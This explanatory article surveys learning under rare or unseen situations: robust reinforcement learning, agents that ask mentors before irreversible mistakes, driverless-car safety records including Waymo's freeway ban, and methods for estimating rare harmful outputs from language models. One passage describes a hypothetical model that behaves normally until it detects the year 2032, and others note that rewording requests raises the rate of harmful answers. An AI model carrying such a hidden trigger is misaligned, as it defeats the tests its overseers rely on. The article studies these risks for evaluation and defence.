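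For example, suppose the shop can hold 20 units, the backlog threshold is 5, and both orders and demand are at most 10 units per period. Placing an order costs 5, each unit held costs 1, and each unit of backlog costs 4. The maximum cost is then 5 + 20 + 4 × 15 = 85. If the shop has a backlog of 2, orders nothing and receives demand for 4 units, the backlog rises to 6, above the threshold. The actual cost is 24, which would give a reward of 0.72. In the model, the cost is instead set to 85, so the reward is zero in this period and all later ones.

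No state can be worth less than this one, so the OPROVI-TV algorithm applies. Its bound on the number of training episodes also holds, with the number of states replaced by the stock capacity plus the backlog threshold (here 25) and the number of actions replaced by the largest order (here 10). For ten periods with ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 25 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

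In return, the learner must assume it earns nothing after the emergency, although a real manager might place a rush order and recover. It also prepares for shifts that no change in demand could cause. A shop with 20 units in stock cannot reach a backlog of 6 in one period if demand is at most 10, but the robust set allows it to jump to the emergency state with probability 0.1. Lu and colleagues accept this because the set also contains every demand shift of the same size, so the guarantee is conservative. Over many periods, these jumps greatly reduce the value the learner can guarantee. In the worst case the jump can happen in each of the ten periods, so even a policy with no costs would have a robust value of only about 5.9 out of 10.

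The assumed value of the emergency must also be low enough. If the backlog reached 15 and nobody placed an order, demand for ten more units would make the next period cost 100, which exceeds the supposed maximum of 85. The designer therefore needs a real emergency procedure that keeps costs below the level in the model.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

A robot can also hand control to a person and learn from what the person does. This is especially useful where the robot could learn by trial and error but a single mistake cannot be undone.

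*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent with two actions. One gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a trap, a state with no reward and no way out. In a second possible environment, the actions are swapped. Unlike the robot on the path, this agent can find out which environment it is in by acting once. But if it chooses wrongly, the knowledge is useless because it is already in the trap. Every algorithm therefore has regret that grows linearly with time in at least one of the two environments.

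Dividing training into episodes hides this problem because each episode starts over. Kosoy points out that algorithms with good regret guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. In a simulator, entering a trap only wastes time. But a real robot might be wrecked whenever it failed to climb out. Ten attempts on the left bank would then wreck one robot on average if that bank is the better one, and eight if it is not.

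Kosoy's solution is an advisor who never enters a trap and takes the best long-term action with at least some minimum probability. The agent keeps a finite list of possible environments and lets the advisor act unless the action it plans to take is safe in every environment still on the list. In the two-action example, one delegation is enough, because the advisor's choice reveals which action is safe.

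In general, as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) grows, the average loss per step shrinks in inverse proportion to the horizon's fourth root, and the number of delegations grows only in proportion to that root. Ignoring the other factors, a horizon of 100 million steps gives an average loss of 0.01 per step and about 100 delegations. But the omitted factors grow quickly with the number of environments on the list.

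### How often the agent has to ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops the strong assumption of a finite list of environments. At each step, the agent observes its situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. A 99.9% chance at each step gives only a 37% chance over 1,000 steps. The total extra risk compared with the mentor therefore has to approach zero, whereas ordinary regret bounds only ensure that the average risk per step shrinks.

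The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor. It also relies on local generalisation, the assumption that if the mentor recommended an action in one situation, taking it in another raises the risk by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

Even so, Plaut and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Each wrong guess adds a risk of 0.000025 on average, and the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe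 is roughly one in 80,000.

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The agent mostly follows a weighted vote among the policies in the class and updates the weights when it asks the mentor what to do. It asks at random from time to time, and also whenever it is about to take an action that it has not seen the mentor choose in a similar enough situation. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the questions about unfamiliar situations keep each mistake small.

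A sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the method to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, irreversible transitions and no resets. The agent must now earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. The paper splits the agent's regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would have reached and the loss from acting worse than the mentor in the states it does reach. If the total extra risk is close to zero, the agent reaches nearly the same states as the mentor, so both losses stay small.

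Suppose n numbers can describe each situation. After T steps, the extra risk in the first paper is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). In the second, the lost reward and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table gives these rates for a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Numbers describing a situation | Extra risk of catastrophe (2024) | Questions (2024) | Questions, and reward lost (2025) |
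|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 370,000 | 180,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 530,000 |

The share of steps on which the agent asks a question approaches zero, but very slowly if n is large. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an initial dataset could greatly reduce the number of questions. They also note that the agent has to measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation.

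One answer about the banks would be enough for the robot, but it has to ask after the move, when it is in the ditch. A robot that asks only about states it encounters in training would never ask about the ditch. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so a mentor who prefers the worse bank would not help the robot choose the better one.

### Recognising the moment to ask

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use a prior instead of a distance to recognise unfamiliar situations. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. As the agent earns good rewards in familiar situations, it assigns less probability to −L there. In a new situation that probability is higher again, and a mentor takes over if the expected average of future rewards drops to −1 or below. With L = 1,000, a 0.2% chance of permanent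 disaster is enough for the mentor to take over. Such a prior cannot determine which bank is better, but it can give the robot a reason to let the mentor choose.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of these safety hand-overs has an upper limit that does not depend on how long the agent runs. The limit can still be large, about 1.4 million steps when γ = 0.99 and the true environment has a prior probability of one in a million. The agent also hands over at random times to explore, but less and less often.

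The safety result covers any event that a short enough program can detect. If L is large enough, the agent's own policy never causes such an event before a mentor has. The agent therefore also avoids harmless new events, including successes beyond its mentors' abilities. The agent is an idealised design that no computer can run exactly.

In *The Oversight Game* (2025), language-model agents trained on simulated tasks with software tools learned when to ask. Over ten training runs, they asked in at least 97.9% of risky states and in 0% to 19.3% of safe ones. They learned this partly from penalties for acting when they should have asked, so the result is weaker evidence about kinds of risk that never occurred in training.

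*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, a robot-learning method that hands control to a person when a state is new to a group of trained policies or when a learned estimate indicates a risk of failure. The designer sets the thresholds for both tests from a budget for human interventions. In a ditch the robot has never entered, the novelty test matters most because the risk estimate may be wrong there. The survey also notes that having fewer takeovers does not necessarily reduce human work, since people may spend more time on demonstrations, corrections and audits.

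### Wording a guarantee

Suppose the robot has completed a million training episodes without a fall, and its developer writes that "the policy is robust to changes of up to 0.1 in any transition probability". A customer would probably take this to mean the policy does nearly as well as possible in the worst such environment. The data cannot support that claim, because the policy may lose 0.07 by choosing the wrong bank.

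The developer can still guarantee a minimum reward. Even if the ditch were worth nothing, the robot would earn 2.71 on average in the worst case, minus a few millionths for falls too rare to have appeared in training. This guarantee requires no data from the ditch, but it gets weaker as episodes get longer. On a similar path with 40 steps, a robot that counts the ditch as worthless can guarantee only about 9.9 out of 40.

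To claim that the policy is close to the best, the developer has to restrict the shifts. The result of Lu and colleagues for sets that limit the ratio between new and old probabilities could support a statement like this:

> With 95% confidence, the policy's worst-case expected reward is within 0.1 of the best achievable, over all environments in which no transition is more than 1.11 times as likely as in training. Each step's reward counts at most 90% as much as the previous step's. The guarantee does not cover environments where transitions that were impossible in training can occur. If the robot enters a state not on the attached list, it stops and calls an operator.

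In the two-state example, this claim is true whichever bank the policy chooses, because none of the environments the claim covers lead to the ditch. This exclusion needs to appear next to the number, or a customer may assume that the number also accounts for falls into the ditch. Listing the states the robot has learned about is safer than listing the ones it hasn't, since the designer may never have thought of the ditch.

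Naming the distance and radius is not enough either, because two definitions of "total variation, radius 0.1" are in use and only one allows new transitions.

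## What does this mean for systems already deployed?

A developer who has never seen an event in a system's record can still estimate an upper limit on how often it happens. If an event has probability r in each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − r)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once r exceeds about 3/n. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, if a fleet of driverless cars has covered 270 million miles without a certain event, the developer can be 95% confident that the event's rate is below about one per 90 million miles.

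But a failure rate is the product of two numbers:

failures per mile = visits to the situation per mile × chance of failure per visit

The rule limits only the product of how often a situation arises and how often the car fails in it, under the conditions in which the cars drove. Suppose a car always fails in a situation that comes up once every 200 million miles on average. It has a 26% chance of driving 270 million miles without a failure. If the situation comes up every 10,000 miles on a new route, the car will fail 20,000 times as often there, even though the car hasn't changed.

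To put an upper bound on the failure rate per visit, the developer has to count visits instead of miles. If the car handled the situation correctly on all of m visits, its failure rate per visit is below about 3/m. A hundred visits without a failure give a bound of 3%. With no visits there is no bound, however many miles the car has driven. The same is true of the robot that has never fallen into the ditch.

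### What the driverless-car record covers

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to road deaths. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

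By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, just short of the 275 million target. Waymo still considers this too few miles to draw conclusions about fatal crashes. The target also assumes a record without any deaths, and a single death raises it to about 435 million miles.

The evidence is much stronger for less severe crashes. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about three where human drivers would have had 58. Three cities had no crashes of this more serious kind, so the rule of three applies directly there.

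| City | Miles without a serious-injury crash | Upper limit per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The limit in Los Angeles is well below the human rate. The record in Atlanta is equally clean but too short to rule out that the cars are worse than human drivers.

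The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo had driven too few freeway miles for a separate analysis. It also includes little or no driving in snow. It pools all versions of Waymo's software, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each.

### The freeway suspension

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its co-chief executive said that "the edge cases are different" on freeways, and an engineering director mentioned construction and police activity (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

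Both caused trouble within a year. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) says the company's June recall report described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones. The cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On November 5, three entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco.

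On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. According to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026), Waymo said the construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions.

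The ban is consistent with the crash figures. A car that enters a work zone without hitting anyone does not add to a count of injuries. The comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, and even an excellent record on surface streets can provide little evidence about a closed freeway lane.

The episode is also not an instance of the impossibility theorem, because Waymo knew about these situations and its cars had encountered them months earlier. Public reports do not establish what data Waymo trains on, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the cars lacked information about closures or failed for another reason.

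The incident near Burlingame also shows why the rule of three can understate the risk. Three cars made the same mistake at the same closure, so their miles were not independent trials. If every car in a fleet runs the same software, one unfamiliar situation can produce many failures at once.

### Making rare events common in tests

Rare events take a long time to observe on the road, so researchers create them. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres around the car under test, then reweighted the results to estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic.

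Training these simulated drivers runs into the same shortage of data, because almost every moment of ordinary driving is uninformative about crashes. Feng and colleagues removed the moments that were not critical to safety, joined the rest together, and trained the learner only on those. They tested a real automated car on highway and urban tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and the method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At that rate, 2,750 to 275,000 miles of testing would replace 275 million ordinary miles.

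Liu and Feng (2024) call the underlying problem the "curse of rarity". They suggest three responses: train on denser data about critical events, improve generalisation and reasoning, and make critical events less frequent. The third has no counterpart in most of the theory covered so far, where the learner has to accept the worst-case shift. For example, a city could send driverless cars the exact location of each road closure, which changes the environment instead of the learner.

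The estimated crash rate depends on the model of ordinary traffic, which Feng and colleagues built from recorded driving. If real drivers start to behave differently, the rate changes. The developer can still combine the test results on how the car responds to a particular manoeuvre with a new estimate of how often that manoeuvre occurs. The tests don't cover manoeuvres that have zero probability in the model.

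Test situations can also come from real accidents. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This test puts the system into states it would seldom reach on the road. It can still miss situations that people handle easily and software does not, since those rarely appear in records of human crashes.

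### Rare answers from language models

Language models, by contrast, handle so many requests that even very rare behaviour happens every day. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*), so a failure that affects one message in a million would occur over 2,500 times a day.

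A failure can be rare because the model seldom gives a bad answer to a particular request, or because few people make the request that triggers it. A developer can study the first kind of failure by submitting the same request many times, which is like starting the robot in the ditch. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) did this with 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

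Making ten thousand attempts per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweight the results. They can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 with 500 samples. The altered model must be able to produce every answer that the original can, and a second model must correctly judge which answers are harmful.

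Liu and colleagues' method leaves the model unchanged. It generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It copies the promising ones, drops some of the common ones, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is correct on average however the answers are sorted, but poor sorting makes individual estimates less precise. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the tail, but the result holds only for one fixed prompt.

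This is a serious restriction because small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. For one question about making someone feel inferior, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A negligible failure could therefore become much more common if people phrase their questions differently.

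### Forecasting from the worst requests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the other kind of rarity. They estimate the probability p that each test request brings out the behaviour, then convert it to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The method assumes that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that the extremes of many random quantities approach. If they do, a graph of the logarithm of the share of requests above each score is a straight line at the high end. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it to larger numbers of requests.

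Suppose −ln p is 12 for the worst request in 100 and 9 for the worst in 1,000. It has shrunk by a quarter, so we forecast that it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests.

| Number of requests | −ln p for the worst | Chance that the worst brings out the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.000006 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.75 | 0.001 |
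| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.06 | 0.006 |

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer.

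The line can only extend a pattern that the test requests show. Suppose one request in 50,000 belongs to a type that always triggers the behaviour, and no other request resembles it. A test of 1,000 requests has a 2% chance of including one. The other 98% of the time, the developer would see a straight line and forecast a worst case below 1% for 100,000 requests. But those 100,000 requests have an 86% chance of including at least one of the dangerous type, which would make the true worst case 100%.

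Jones and colleagues also assume that requests after release come from the same distribution as the test requests, and they leave changes in that distribution to later work. Angell and colleagues likewise forecast the risk of unseen requests by splitting one collection at random, so both parts have the same distribution.

### Estimating without finding an example

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies rare behaviour because the distribution of inputs may change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk by an ARC researcher, gives the extreme example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Requests from earlier years would almost never trigger the rare behaviour, but from 2032 nearly every request could.

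Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest testing such a model on a distribution wide enough to give every possible future input at least a tiny probability. This resembles changing the simulator so that the robot can fall into the ditch. The tester then has to estimate probabilities far too small to measure by random sampling.

The researchers compared methods for estimating how often a random input would make a small language model, with one to four layers, choose a particular next word or word fragment. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. To find the true values, they ran the model on more than four billion inputs.

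Some methods search for inputs that trigger the output, then reweight the results to correct for the search. Quadratic Logit Decomposition needs no such input. It records the model's internal state on n random inputs, splits each state into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This gives n² artificial states, so 65,000 runs produce over four billion. The estimate is accurate if the two parts vary independently. The search methods did better overall, and both approaches beat plain random sampling.

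*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows that the search methods often find no triggering input for the rarest outputs and so estimate a probability of zero, while the recombination method tends to overestimate. The paper's own method moves through the space of internal states in stages, each closer to the rare output, and multiplies the probabilities of passing from one stage to the next. It usually had less bias, but the recombination method did better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily. The new method also assumes the internal states follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution, and the researchers trace some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tail.

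ARC has since found a way to avoid sampling in a much simpler case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates how a known distribution of inputs changes as it passes through each layer of a network. With the compute needed for about 5,700 samples, the method's relative error stayed under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than one in 5,700. However, the networks had random weights, and the guarantees do not extend to trained ones.

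The methods depend on very different assumptions about what the tests did not reach.

| Work | What is rare | Main assumption about the unseen part |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | A request that brings out the behaviour | The highest scores follow a Gumbel tail, and the mix of requests stays the same |
| Angell and colleagues | A harmful answer to a given request | The altered model can produce every answer the original can |
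| Liu and colleagues | An answer with a high score for some trait | The prompt stays the same |
| Wu and Hilton, recombination method | An input that triggers a given output | Two parts of the internal state are independent |
| Parulekar and Liu | An input that triggers a given output | Internal states follow a chosen heavy-tailed distribution |
| Wu and colleagues | A network output above a threshold | The weights are random and the inputs follow a known distribution |

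Wu and colleagues hope eventually to train networks with such calculations. Ordinary training may never sample a dangerous event, so the model does not learn to avoid it. A calculated estimate could include events that never occurred during training. This method would work only if the developer could already specify which outcomes are dangerous.

That condition fails for the robot. An engineer can inspect its policy to see which bank it would choose, without waiting for a fall, but the policy contains no information about which bank is better. Methods that estimate a model's rare behaviour show what the model would do. Someone still has to know whether that would be right, as people usually do for a request about making poison.

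### Where the theorem holds and where it is an analogy

A small controller could meet the conditions of Lu and colleagues' theorem exactly if it was trained in a single simulator, stores a separate entry for each state and is not updated after release. Driverless cars and language models do not meet them, because they generalise between situations and their developers can combine recorded data, simulation, human demonstrations and written text. The theorem therefore does not imply that these systems must fail in rare situations, and such a failure would not show that the theorem explains it.

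The more general argument about two worlds still applies if two possible worlds would produce the same data from every source the developer uses but require different actions. For a deployed system, it is hard to tell whether any such pair remains. A human demonstration or a line in a road-safety manual may be enough to rule out such a pair.

The theorem applies least to systems that change after release, because real-world use then provides new data. Suppose a fleet of robots works on a slippery path where one run in ten leads to the ditch, and all the robots choose the worse bank. With the success rates from the two-state example, each fall loses 0.7 units of reward. If the developer reviews the first ten falls and corrects every robot, the total loss is about 7 units. Without the correction, the fleet would lose 7,000 units over 100,000 runs.

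This works only if the failures are visible, the robots survive them, and the correction succeeds. The last condition can be hard to meet. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026), the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May.

An update also weakens the old record as evidence. Incident-free miles driven by last year's software are direct evidence about that software. To use them as evidence for the new version, someone has to argue that it is at least as good in the same situations.

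### Watching how often situations come up

A shift in how often a system visits different states can turn a harmless weakness into a common failure, so a developer should monitor visits as well as failures. A change in visits is also much easier to detect than a weakness. Suppose a situation came up three times in ten million test runs, then three times in the first 10,000 runs after release. If the rate had not changed, the chance of seeing it so often would be about five in a billion, so the developer can be sure that something has changed. But even if the system handled all three cases correctly, its failure rate in that situation could still be as high as 63%.

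The rule of three can set a limit in advance. If the system handled a situation correctly on all m test visits, and the developer tolerates t failures per mile, the tests support at most

visits per mile = t × m / 3

After 300 clean passes through work zones, a developer that tolerates one failure per million miles can let its cars encounter at most one work zone per 10,000 miles. If a new service area has one per 1,000 miles, the developer needs 3,000 clean passes first. Until then, it can keep the cars out of the area or have them use a fallback action in work zones.

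Some shifts are easy to foresee because the developer causes them. Opening a freeway service or moving to a city with snow changes which situations the cars meet, and the developer can estimate the new frequencies from maps, weather records and human-driven cars before carrying passengers. Other shifts come without warning, such as the flooded streets and power outage that CBS News also lists among the conditions that disrupted Waymo's service. A power outage can put many cars in the same unusual situation within minutes, so a developer who reviews the count once a month would notice the change too late.

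The count should not depend only on what the system recognises. Waymo's June recall concerned software that had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. A car cannot log a visit to a closure it does not recognise, so its own records would be least reliable where they matter most. Road authorities' lists of closures, police reports and passenger complaints can supply an independent count.

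For language models, Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest probability of the unwanted behaviour among recent requests and updating the forecast as new requests arrive. This would reveal a gradual drift towards riskier requests and show how much longer the model could run at low risk. It would give less warning of a deliberate attack, because people who find a request that triggers the behaviour can repeat and share it, and its frequency may jump from almost zero to thousands a day.
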